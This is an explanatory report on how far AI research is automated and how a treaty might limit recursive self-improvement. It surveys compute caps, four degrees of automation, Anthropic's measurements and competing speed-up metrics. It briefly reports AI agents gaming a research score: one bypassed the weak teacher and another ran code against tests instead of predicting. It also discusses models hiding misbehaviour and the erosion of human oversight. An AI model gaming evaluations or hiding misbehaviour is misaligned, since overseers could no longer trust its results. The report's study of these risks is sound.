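# Degrees of automation in AI research and where a treaty limit could fall

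## How AI research is done and why a treaty might limit its automation

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of making AI systems better, which includes thinking up methods, writing code, running experiments, training models and studying the results. Until a few years ago, people did nearly all of this work. AI systems now write most of the code at the leading companies and carry out a growing share of the experiments, so each generation of AI helps build the next. In September 2026, during the UN General Assembly, a group of civil-society organisations asked governments to limit this process until developers can carry it out safely. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) calls for negotiations on international thresholds and on an authority able to verify them. Any such threshold would have to fall somewhere within ordinary research work.

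### One cycle of research

A modern AI model consists of hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers, called weights, which turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. A training run sets the weights by processing a huge body of data on specialised chips, thousands of them for the largest models, and adjusting the weights a little at a time to reduce the model's errors. The computing power this uses is called compute, and engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. According to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), the total compute used in training is a key determinant of what a model can do.

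Suppose a team wants its model to get better at mathematics. The research cycle begins with an idea, perhaps that a different mix of training data would help. A laboratory usually has more ideas than it can test, so most of the skill lies in choosing among them. Researchers call this skill research taste. Choosing takes almost no compute, and people have done it so far, but AI could take over some of it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on standard tests, and sometimes beat human experts.

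The team then designs an experiment. It might train two small models that differ only in their data, and decide beforehand which test score would count as success. Someone has to collect or generate the data, then write and debug the code that trains and tests both models. AI has changed this step more than any other. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged that May, up from the low single digits before February 2025.

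When the experiment runs, compute becomes the main cost. A small trial may need only a few chips, while a large one must run on many machines, and someone must watch it for failures, which can be obscure. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer asked Claude to investigate, and in about two hours it found the debugging setting responsible and confirmed a fix, work that would normally have taken a person two or three days. This saves the engineer's time, but a run that needs a week of chip time still needs a week, whether a person or an AI started it.

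The team then analyzes the results by plotting the scores, looking for patterns across runs and deciding whether the difference is real or noise. Most cycles end there and feed the next round of ideas. Now and then a result is good enough that the team considers scaling up, which here means putting the new data mix into a full-sized training run. A mistake at this point ties up a large part of a company's chips, and results from small models do not always hold in larger ones. When Anthropic set a group of Claude agents to work on an open problem in AI safety, the method they found did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

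### Why the work can feed on itself

Developers can improve AI by using more compute for training or by finding methods that get more out of the same compute. The second is called algorithmic progress, and most research cycles are attempts at it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model to a given level falls threefold each year, which compounds to 27-fold over three years. Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, brought a 7.2-fold saving by itself, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

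Better methods produce a better model, which takes over more of the research cycle and so helps produce the next methods sooner. The mathematician I. J. Good described the end point in 1965, writing that "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines" (quoted in Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026). People in the field now speak of recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that design and build their own successors, which then do the same. Chan and colleagues say automated researchers might speed up research because many copies can work in parallel if there is enough compute to run them, they work around the clock and faster than people, and their ideas may eventually be better too.

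Whether AI research keeps accelerating as models improve depends on how hard each further improvement is to find. In an invented example, the first model takes twelve months of work, and each model makes research one and a half times as fast as the previous one did. If every improvement took the same amount of work, the second model would take eight months, the third a little over five, and an endless series of models would take three years in total. If each improvement took one and a half times as much work as the last, the extra work would cancel the extra speed and every model would take twelve months. No real laboratory could finish an endless series, because chips can only run so fast. Anthropic expects that once AI systems can build their successors unaided, the pace will depend on the supply of compute and the discovery of more efficient methods.

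### The case for a limit

Faster research brings forward both useful abilities and dangerous ones, such as help in making weapons of mass destruction. Chan and colleagues worry about the order in which these abilities arrive. An AI system that can forecast biological attacks protects people much more if it comes before systems that help someone mount one. Safety research may well come late because its results are harder to measure. An automated researcher can keep searching for faster code because it can time each attempt, but it has no reliable measure of safety if a model has learned to hide its misbehaviour and so appears safer.

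Workers and institutions also need time to adjust. Displaced workers have to retrain, and legislators in a hurry may write rules that are too broad or unenforceable. AI companies have accepted for some time that automated research is a risk they must manage. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) collects their statements, including Google DeepMind's concern about "the unsafe attainment or proliferation of other powerful AI models".

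Chan and colleagues define human oversight as understanding the R&D process and exercising informed control over it. They examine the gap between the oversight the work needs and what it gets. Automated researchers can produce more code and decisions than people have time to review, and each decision matters more when progress is quick. A company may also employ fewer researchers, with less of the hands-on knowledge that lets a person notice an error. Anthropic reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck there. At the extreme, a handful of people could decide which capabilities a company builds, with hardly anyone in a position to object.

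Automation could also narrow the gap. AI agents leave detailed logs, and a company can monitor them continuously, which no human employee would accept. Researchers who no longer write code have more time to check it, but they may equally use that time to make the models more capable, and competition encourages them to.

### The case against

A limit would hold back benefits along with dangers. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, argues for regulating dangerous applications while improving the underlying technology as quickly as possible. Scher and colleagues of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, acknowledge that their own draft treaty would mean giving up beneficial capabilities, the American lead in AI, some confidentiality under inspection, and money for industry and investors.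 They add that governments could abuse the monitoring powers. According to Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, the lost benefits are why most proposals plan for the limit to end one day.

The most common practical objection is that rivals who do not sign could catch up. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a situation in which each company might prefer that all slow down, but loses by slowing alone. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the researchers expected another developer to catch up in a couple of years. Signatories would also be tempted to cheat, and Anthropic points out that a training run is far easier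 to conceal than a missile silo. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, gave a slowdown "zero chance".

Diplomacy so far gives him some support. The President of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the leaders of Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and others signed in September, asks UN member states to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed". It names no threshold, and neither the United States nor China signed it. In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) responded for the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning think tank, that countries should press companies to limit recursive self-improvement now and invest in hardware verification so that a later deal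 can include the United States and China. The objection about rivals is serious, but it applies to a limit that nobody can verify. Anthropic has said that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

Other critics doubt that the loop will run fast enough to justify any of this. Matthew Barnett, co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, points to shortages of data and compute. Giansiracusa thinks the growing share of AI-written code shows that AI is a helpful tool, not that it has made a great leap. Anthropic considers a stall possible but unlikely. These remarks date from June 2026. In November, the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic's models had made about two years' progress in one year. Salvaggio, himself a sceptic, reports this estimate but notes that Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence. Part of the case for a limit would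 hold even if the loop ran slowly, because oversight can weaken if people at a laboratory stop understanding how its models are improved.

### Two jobs for a level of automation

Many proposals for limiting AI by treaty rest on a compute cap, a limit on the compute anyone may use to train a model. A cap is practical to monitor because training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain, so inspectors can trace the chips and watch how their owners use them. But algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed to reach a given capability. At the threefold yearly rate, a developer who stayed under a fixed cap for three years could train a model that would have needed 27 times the permitted compute when the treaty began. Finke therefore expects AI to keep improving under a cap, and Scher and colleagues add restrictions on research to the cap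 they propose.

A treaty could forbid a level of automation directly. The parties would promise that no developer in their territory lets AI do a stated part of the research, and a breach would be something a company did on a particular day and could stop doing. Existing drafts come close to this form. *Article VIII* of the draft treaty on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes better methods for creating frontier models a category of "Restricted Research", which an agency then classifies as controlled or banned. The article restricts research by subject, whoever does it, whereas a clause on automation would restrict it by who or what does the work and could leave human researchers free to carry on. Inspectors would need to see inside the laboratory to check which experiments a person chose, what the AI agents had permission to do, and what was recorded in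 the logs.

A treaty can instead cap training compute to prevent AI research from reaching a given level of automation. Scher and colleagues take this approach because they want to halt progress before anyone creates systems able to automate AI research. Negotiators would estimate how much training compute might produce such a system, subtract a margin for error and write the result into the treaty. Inspectors would check chips and training runs, and would never have to judge how automated a laboratory was. The hard part would be the estimate, which would become more outdated each year as algorithms improved.

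A cap on training also has to take effect before a model can do the research, because the owner of such a model could use it without any further training. Scher and colleagues accept that once such a model exists, a treaty would have to control the running of models too, by more invasive means. Companies already hand much of their engineering to AI, and a cap on new training cannot undo that, so the cap has to be set at a level of automation that AI has not yet reached.

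A phrase that works well for setting the size of a compute cap can fail as a prohibition, and vice versa. A cap could reasonably be sized to guard against "AI systems able to do all of a laboratory's research", but a ban on such systems would be nearly useless because inspectors would find little evidence of an ability that nobody is using. Inspectors could check records for violations of a rule such as "No AI agent may start a large training run without a named person's approval", but that rule doesn't help decide how much compute is too much.

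The available definitions don't settle the matter either. AI Safety Connect objects that companies currently set, measure and judge their own limits. Jackson, in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the US think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, still asks how to tell routine AI development from recursive self-improvement. Finke, writing about the conditions for relaxing a cap, observes that a condition that tracks the true risk closely is generally harder to verify. A limit on automation faces the same trade-off. Governments that distrust each other would need a limit set at a level of automation they all define the same way, and they would have to accept the same evidence that someone had crossed it.

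## Sorting research work into four degrees of automation

Nearly every step of the research cycle now involves some use of AI, so a rule against using AI in research would affect every laboratory. A narrower limit has to distinguish the decisions people still make from those they have handed over to AI. This can be done for any piece of work by asking who sets the goal, who chooses the method, who runs the work, and who judges the result. Research falls into four degrees of automation depending on the answers.

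| Degree | Who sets the goal? | Who chooses the method? | Who runs the work? | Who judges the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding assistance | A person | A person | AI writes the code; a person runs it | A person |
| Automated engineering | A person | AI | AI | AI tests its work against the stated goal; a person accepts the finished software |
| Automated experimentation | A person | AI, which designs the experiments | AI | AI interprets each experiment and picks the next; a person judges the final finding |
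| Automated research direction | AI, which also divides the compute among questions | AI | AI | AI; people may review afterwards |

The team that wants its model to get better at mathematics can again serve as an example. With coding assistance, a researcher asks for a function that blends two sets of training data in a given proportion, then runs it and checks the output. With automated engineering, the researcher asks for a working pipeline that trains two small models on different blends and reports their scores, and AI decides how to build it. With automated experimentation, the researcher asks for a blend that raises the score by two points within 500 hours of chip time, and AI proposes blends, tests them, drops the failures and reports what it found. With automated research direction, AI decides without being asked to work on data, giving it a tenth of the laboratory's chips and giving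 some other idea none.

Engineering and experimentation differ in what counts as finished. Engineering is finished when the software works, and AI can usually check that by running it. An experiment ends in a claim, such as that a particular blend helps and the gain wasn't luck, and someone has to decide whether the evidence supports it.

The question about goals can be hard to answer, because an agent told to improve a maths score sets itself dozens of smaller goals along the way, and each could pass for a goal that AI chose. One workable rule is to count only goals that have their own compute budget, since whoever allocates the compute decides what gets studied. If the four answers point to different degrees, the work belongs to the highest degree whose defining decision AI made. For example, a project in which AI picked the question and people did all the coding would be unusual, but it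 would still count as automated research direction.

### Other ways to divide the same work

Economists often track automation with O\*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 American jobs into tasks. Its tasks are too broad to be much use for AI laboratories, so Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a finer list of over sixty tasks, sorted into six categories that follow the research cycle. The category "Run", for instance, covers monitoring training runs, keeping large clusters of chips working, and keeping publicly available models stable.

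Epoch AI's researchers rated each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. At 0 nobody uses AI, and at 1 it is occasionally convenient. At 2 it assists, while a person mostly directs the work and reviews everything. At 3 it collaborates, doing large parts of the task under close direction. At 4 it leads, completing most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. At 5 it is autonomous. The ratings are the researchers' own impressions, and they call the exercise quite subjective.

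These ratings don't correspond to the four degrees, because they measure how much of a task AI does, regardless of what the task decides. Suppose AI earned a 4 on three tasks that Epoch AI mentions. Leading the repair of a failing training run would be automated engineering, since a person sets the goal and AI works out how to reach it. Leading the choice of the next experiment would be automated experimentation. Leading the decision to scale up a new training recipe would determine how a large part of a company's chips is used, which comes close to automated research direction even if a person approves. AI's rating on writing summary memos could rise from 0 to 5 without changing who decides anything. An average over the whole list would hide these differences.

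Chan and colleagues, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), divide the research pipeline into four stages: coming up with ideas and ranking them, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. These stages are kinds of work, and AI can do a little or a lot of each. Their examples range from a simple hypothesis generator to teams of artificial researchers carrying out the whole pipeline. A hypothesis generator works in the ideas stage, but it falls well short of automated research direction as long as a person picks from its suggestions. They also expect people's work to shift towards verifying that AI designed and ran the experiments correctly.

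The survey *AutoResearch AI* (2026) comes closer to the four questions. Its scale runs from L0, where people do everything, to L4, where AI carries out research from end to end. The levels differ in who controls the workflow, executes it, validates the results and bears scientific responsibility. At L2, AI does substantial work and people verify it. L3 begins only when AI coordinates large parts of the workflow and produces credible results without routine human checks. The survey places The AI Scientist at L2 because people still have to assess its output, although the system goes from an idea to a finished manuscript. Automated engineering and automated experimentation can both fall within L2, so negotiators could not use this scale to distinguish a laboratory where AI builds software from one where AI decides what an experiment has shown.

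### Code and engineering

In *When AI Builds AI*, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) judged that the existing evidence is not enough to measure automated research and comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Much of the detailed evidence is Anthropic's account of its own work.

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged, counting as Claude's only lines that reached production and that the company could trace to it. Anthropic considers this figure conservative because the tracing has gaps and other software generated some of the remaining lines. Its leaders put the share at 90 percent or more when scripts and experimental code are included. But a share of code proves only that a laboratory has reached coding assistance, because it counts Claude's lines the same way whether an engineer dictated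 the function or handed over the whole problem.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) is more helpful on who decides what. It analyses about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Claude did more work per instruction when the person knew more about the subject. The users came from many occupations, so the sessions are not a sample of AI research, but they show that ordinary use of a coding agent already leans towards automated engineering.

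Anthropic also runs the same engineering test on every model it releases. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks, by repeatedly rewriting, running and timing it. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. Anthropic describes the test as a miniature research loop. By the four questions it is automated engineering, because people set the goal and the measure in advance and every attempt is judged by its running time. The size of the speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a real-world training speed-up. Comparing models with each other is sounder, because they all start from the same code.

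In everyday engineering, Claude succeeded on 76 percent of the most open-ended tasks that staff gave Claude Code in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. Another copy of Claude judged the sessions, counting one as a success only if the agent clearly finished the job without needing correction. So on roughly a quarter of these tasks, a person still had to step in or the work failed.

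For *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight researchers, all of whom expected engineering to drive automation for the next five years. Their accounts suggested that coming up with hypotheses took little time, while coding and debugging took a great deal. Only two thought that agents would be implementing code and experiments from plain-language descriptions within that time, but agents were doing so by April 2026.

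### Automated experimentation

In that month Anthropic published a project in which AI agents did the experimental work themselves. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 took on a problem in AI safety: how a weak model can usefully train a stronger one, as people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The score was the share of a performance gap that a training method recovers:

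(strong model's result after weak training − weak teacher's result) ÷ (strong model's best possible result − weak teacher's result)

A score of 0 means the strong model did no better than its teacher, and a score of 1 means it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two researchers spent seven days refining four methods from earlier work and reached 0.23. The agents then worked for five more days, 800 hours across all copies, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, they spent about 112 hours, so the agents worked roughly seven times as many.

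| Part of the project | Who did it | Degree it points to |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | People, who wanted one with a single objective score | Below automated research direction |
| Defining the score and choosing the two models | People | Below automated research direction |
| Choosing starting points | People, who gave each agent a different and deliberately vague hint | Below automated research direction |
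| Proposing hypotheses | Agents | Automated experimentation |
| Writing code and running trials | Agents, using a server that returned scores | Automated engineering or higher |
| Interpreting results and choosing the next trial | Agents, which shared findings on a forum | Automated experimentation |
| Catching attempts to game the score | People | Below automated research direction |
| Testing the best methods on other data and at production scale | People | Below automated research direction |

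The project was automated experimentation because AI made the decisions that define that degree, while people decided what to study. Anthropic wrote in its June essay that "Direction-setting was the only meaningful role a human played", but people also did the judging. One agent noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, so it skipped the teacher and told the strong model to pick that answer. Another was supposed to predict whether pieces of code were correct, but ran them against tests and read off the results instead. People detected and disqualified these entries.

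People also tested how well the results generalized. The best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, and it brought no statistically significant gain when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production systems. Without the vague hints, the agents settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still scored almost three times as high as the two researchers. Prescribing a workflow made the agents' results much worse.

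Anthropic suggests that agents may make up for a lack of research taste by trying a very large number of ideas. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well a model chooses experiments. The model receives a research problem and describes each experiment in words. A separate coding agent, the same one for every participant, then writes the code, runs the experiment on a single chip and reports back. Each attempt gets 40 hours of chip time. The eight tasks include preparing training data, training language models and protecting models against hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. At least two experts attempted each task under the same conditions, without AI help in designing experiments, and the best human attempt at each task served as the baseline.

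A model's compute multiplier is the chip time the expert needed to reach a given score divided by the chip time the model needed to reach the same score. If the expert finished after 40 hours and the model passed the expert's final score after 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, and its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, regardless of chip time, has doubled only every 14.6 months, and that rate hasn't accelerated.

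Unlike most frontier research, the tasks come with a fast and reliable score. On four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method, so the models had to build their own measure of progress, and Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop isn't statistically significant with so few tasks. The experts had access to the score, so 0.54 probably understates how the model would compare with people who also had to work without it.

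Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 final submissions by how far they departed from published work. None contained a component new to the literature. The experts' submissions, 72 percent of which combined known components, did not either, so the tasks may leave little room for invention. In a side test on 1,173 experiments, models predicted the scores, and the best closed about half the gap between the accuracy of a naive guess and the highest accuracy that random variation allows. Better prediction reduces chip use because researchers can skip experiments whose results are already clear.

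The models lagged behind the experts in judging results. The strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied between repeated runs, and later ignored any gain smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its results. In automated experimentation, AI makes this judgement.

### Automated research direction

Jaffe and Sherburn include choosing problems worth solving in research taste, but TasteVal leaves it out, and hardly anyone else has measured it. The closest test is one Anthropic ran on real sessions from January to March 2026, in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as a training run that kept crashing. Anthropic found 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour, showed various Claude models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session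 turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64 percent in April 2026.

The sample favours the models because it includes only moments when the person had gone astray. On another 127 moments, where the person's move was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20 percent of the time. If the best model won 64 percent of the first kind of moment and 20 percent of the second, it would beat the person more than half the time overall only if people went astray in over two thirds of all moments. The rise from 51 to 64 percent is better evidence than either figure alone. The test measures automated experimentation, because the models chose a step within an investigation that a person had already begun and were not asked which investigation to start.

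Anthropic reported in June that large gaps remained in Claude's ability to choose goals in both engineering and research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found no highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training. Anthropic argues that the gap in choosing goals may matter less than it seems, because paradigm-shifting ideas arrive years apart and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If that is right, a limit set at automated research direction would not prevent most of the acceleration.

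### The 26 percent estimate

In September 2026 Anthropic tried to measure the whole mix of its work. According to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI R&D work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, messages and documents of July 2026, and sorted them into 542 groups, 378 of them at the finest level of detail. Claude studied how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated each kind on Epoch AI's scale. More than 90 percent of the work reached "collaborates" or higher, and none reached "autonomous".

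"Leads" here means level 4 on Epoch AI's scale, which applies to debugging as well as experiment design, so the 26 percent doesn't correspond to any one of the four degrees. The rise may be steep partly because of the cut-off. If most tasks were at 3 in February and a quarter of them moved up one level, the share at 4 would jump from almost nothing to a quarter, even though the typical task hadn't changed. Over 64 percent of the work was at "collaborates" in August, and if all of it moved up one level, the share at "leads" would exceed 90 percent. Claude was also grading work that Claude had done. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company.

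### How sorting goes wrong

Companies already count lines of code, but the share written by AI is an unreliable measure of how automated research is. One guess, in a post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, is that engineers whose AI wrote 90 percent of their code would still be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very low value. AI can therefore write a large share of the code while providing only coding assistance. Research can also be more automated with little AI-written code, as when an agent runs a hundred experiments by changing one number in a settings file.

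AI's share of the work also changes when the work itself changes. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog objected that the "fraction of work done by AIs" ignores the way AI alters what a company does. In April 2026, by Anthropic's account, Claude shipped over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years, and Anthropic cites this as work that would not have happened otherwise. Such work raises AI's share without taking anything from people. In a hypothetical laboratory with 100 hours of human work a week, AI could add 50 hours' worth of cleaning up and reach a one-third share while every person carried on as before. Tasks can also disappear. Epoch AI gives the example of memos that summarise key takeaways, which AI systems may not need if they can communicate in other ways. The four questions avoid this problem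 as long as they apply to one piece of work at a time, but it returns if the answers are turned into a percentage.

An engineer who approves a thousand-line change in ten seconds has signed it but left the judgement to the AI. Oversight in Chan and colleagues' sense requires a person who knows enough to reject the work and has time to check it. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes to Anthropic's code before they merge. Anthropic tested it on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. This helps, but it also tempts human reviewers to rely on Claude's review of its own code. The end of routine human checking is much of the difference between L2 and L3 on the *AutoResearch AI* scale, and a laboratory could move from one to the other without anyone deciding to. The people who threw out the gamed entries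 in the weak-to-strong project were plainly judging, but a log of nothing but approvals is much weaker evidence of human judgement.

Finally, a degree of automation belongs to a project, meaning one goal with its own compute budget, rather than to a whole company. In the spring of 2026, nine agents at Anthropic designed every experiment in one project while the company's researchers chose their own next steps in others, so the question of whether Anthropic "has reached" automated experimentation has no useful answer. Inspectors who sampled only a laboratory's production code would find coding assistance and automated engineering, and could miss a handful of agents running experiments on a few chips. If they did find those agents, a ban on all automated experimentation would put the company in breach over an $18,000 project, so a limit has to state how much work at a given degree is too much.

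## Choosing what "twice as fast" measures

A treaty could limit automation by its effect on speed, for example by applying once AI makes research twice as fast. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all written speed thresholds into their safety policies, and treaty negotiators would probably start from that language. But "twice as fast" can describe at least four quantities, and one laboratory can score very differently on each. In 2026 Anthropic reported that its engineers were merging 8 times as much code as in 2024, that its researchers thought they were getting about 4 times as much done, and that AI had not yet made its research twice as fast overall.

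A speed-up is the ratio of the current pace to a baseline. The baseline can be the pace in a past period, such as 2024, which anyone can look up. It can also be a counterfactual, an estimate of how fast the same company would be moving today without AI, which nobody can observe. The two baselines give the same answer only if nothing but AI has changed since the past period. AI companies have also hired staff and bought far more chips in that time.

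### Four quantities

| Quantity | What it counts | Usual baseline | What it assumes would have happened without AI | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code output | Lines of code each engineer adds to the company's software per day | An earlier year at the same company | Engineers would have kept to the old pace, and a line is worth as much as it was then | Count lines in the code repository |
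| Researcher productivity (uplift) | How many times more a person gets done with AI than without it, on a stated kind of work | The same person without AI | The person would have done the same projects by hand | Controlled trials or staff surveys |
| Algorithmic progress | How fast the compute needed to reach a given ability falls | A past rate, such as threefold a year | The same researchers would have found better methods at the old rate | Reach the same score with old and new methods and compare the compute |
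| Overall capability | How fast the best models improve, whatever the cause | A past period, or an estimate of today's pace without AI | Chips, staff and data would have grown just as they did | Combine many test scores into an index and compare its slope over time |

Code output is the easiest of these to check, because the repository records every merged line and an inspector could repeat the count. It is also the least direct measure of progress in AI. Anthropic notes that GitHub, the platform where most of the world's software is built, saw about one billion code commits (saved changes) in all of 2025 and was on pace for roughly 14 billion a year by mid-2026. That increase does not mean the world's software was improving 14 times as fast.

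Uplift is closer to what people usually mean by working faster, but it depends on which work counts. In an earlier staff survey at Anthropic, people reported a 50 percent gain in productivity, an uplift of 1.5. They were spending only slightly less time on each kind of task and producing considerably more. About 27 percent of the work they did with Claude was on tasks they would not otherwise have done. Counting those extra tasks at full value gives a larger uplift than counting only the projects already planned.

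The most reliable way to measure uplift is to randomly assign tasks to be done with or without AI and time them. Surveys are cheaper but much weaker. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and judged that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. Its objections included the small sample, the coarse questions and their framing, and it cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

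Algorithmic progress compounds, so at the threefold yearly rate, doubling its speed means a ninefold gain in one year, not a sixfold one. Measuring this requires comparing the old method with the new one, but companies keep their best methods secret. Some gains cannot be measured this way at all, because no practical amount of compute would have brought the old method to the new result.

Overall capability growth depends on algorithmic progress and other factors, above all the growth in compute. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which a developer uses three times as much compute and gets three times as much out of each operation, for a ninefold effective increase. Twice that pace would be an 81-fold increase in a year. If AI doubles the speed of algorithmic progress alone, while compute still grows threefold, the year brings a 3 × 9 = 27-fold increase. That used to take a year and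 a half, so the overall speed-up is 1.5. To double the overall pace without faster compute growth, AI would have to triple the pace of algorithmic progress.

Outsiders cannot observe effective compute, so METR worked from test scores when it studied Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. It took Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI maintains and compared how steeply scores had climbed before and after October 2025 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). The later slope was 1.9 times the earlier one for Anthropic's models, but only 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it is unclear how well the result carries over to more complex work.

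### Anthropic's figures for 2026

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality. The opening of the essay that reports this figure also gives an eightfold increase, but relative to the average for 2021 to 2025. Output per engineer was flat until 2024 and rose during 2025, so that average must be higher than the 2024 level, and output cannot be exactly eight times both. The difference may disappear in rounding, but it would matter to a government accused of exceeding a limit.

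Anthropic's October 2026 securities filing put daily code per engineer in the third quarter at over 45 times the 2024 level, Infobae reported that month. If this figure and the earlier one count the same thing, code per engineer rose more than fivefold in three months. Nothing else Anthropic has published suggests that its research sped up nearly as much over the summer.

The uplift figure comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 employees across Anthropic's research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about 4 times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI model. The question asked only about the kinds of projects people would have worked on anyway, which made it more careful than most. Anthropic still expects the true figure was somewhat lower, since many respondents may not have considered possible biases and METR has found that software developers can overestimate how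 much AI helps them. But it finds it plausible that a significant fraction of its technical staff do their core work several times faster.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, gave a much lower figure for the overall speedup. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company publicly said AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company was comparing its pace with how fast the work would go without AI.

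Much of the gap arises because research includes steps that faster coding does not shorten, such as waiting for an experiment to finish. The dates of the figures don't explain it, because the lowest estimate came five months after the survey, when the models were better. Specialists have no agreed way to convert one figure into another. Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out researcher uplift from the eightfold rise in code, and noted that others at METR disagreed with his assumptions and conclusion. If a treaty had banned making research "twice as fast" without saying what to measure, Anthropic would have been in breach in the first half of 2026 judged by its code output and its survey, but within the limit judged by its own estimate of overall progress.

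### How Anthropic's threshold changed

Anthropic has repeatedly rewritten the threshold for automated research in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. In an early version, preserved in the AGORA database as *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, one sentence covered AI that could either do all the work of an entry-level researcher or cause "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic split the two criteria in March 2025.

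The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) set its lower threshold at the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, which is a test of replacement rather than speed. The upper threshold was a dramatic acceleration in effective scaling, meaning growth in training compute adjusted for better methods. Anthropic estimated that between 2018 and 2024 compute had grown 4.2-fold a year, more efficient algorithms had added a factor of 2.8, and improvements made after the main training run had added an informally estimated factor of 3. Together these multiply to about 35 a year. The upper threshold was two such years of growth within one year, which is 35 × 35, or a little over 1,200. Anthropic rounded this to about 1,000.

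That definition had an exact baseline, but it measured the world's most capable model, so a rival's progress could have triggered Anthropic's threshold. The heading referred to an ability to cause acceleration, but the numerical test required only that effective compute grow fast enough, whatever the cause, so a surge in chip spending would have counted towards it.

In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower level, but added that ruling it out with confidence was becoming more difficult and more subjective than the company would like. Two weeks later it published version 3.0, which dropped the entry-level researcher threshold. The announcement explained that preset capability levels had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated" (Anthropic, 2026).

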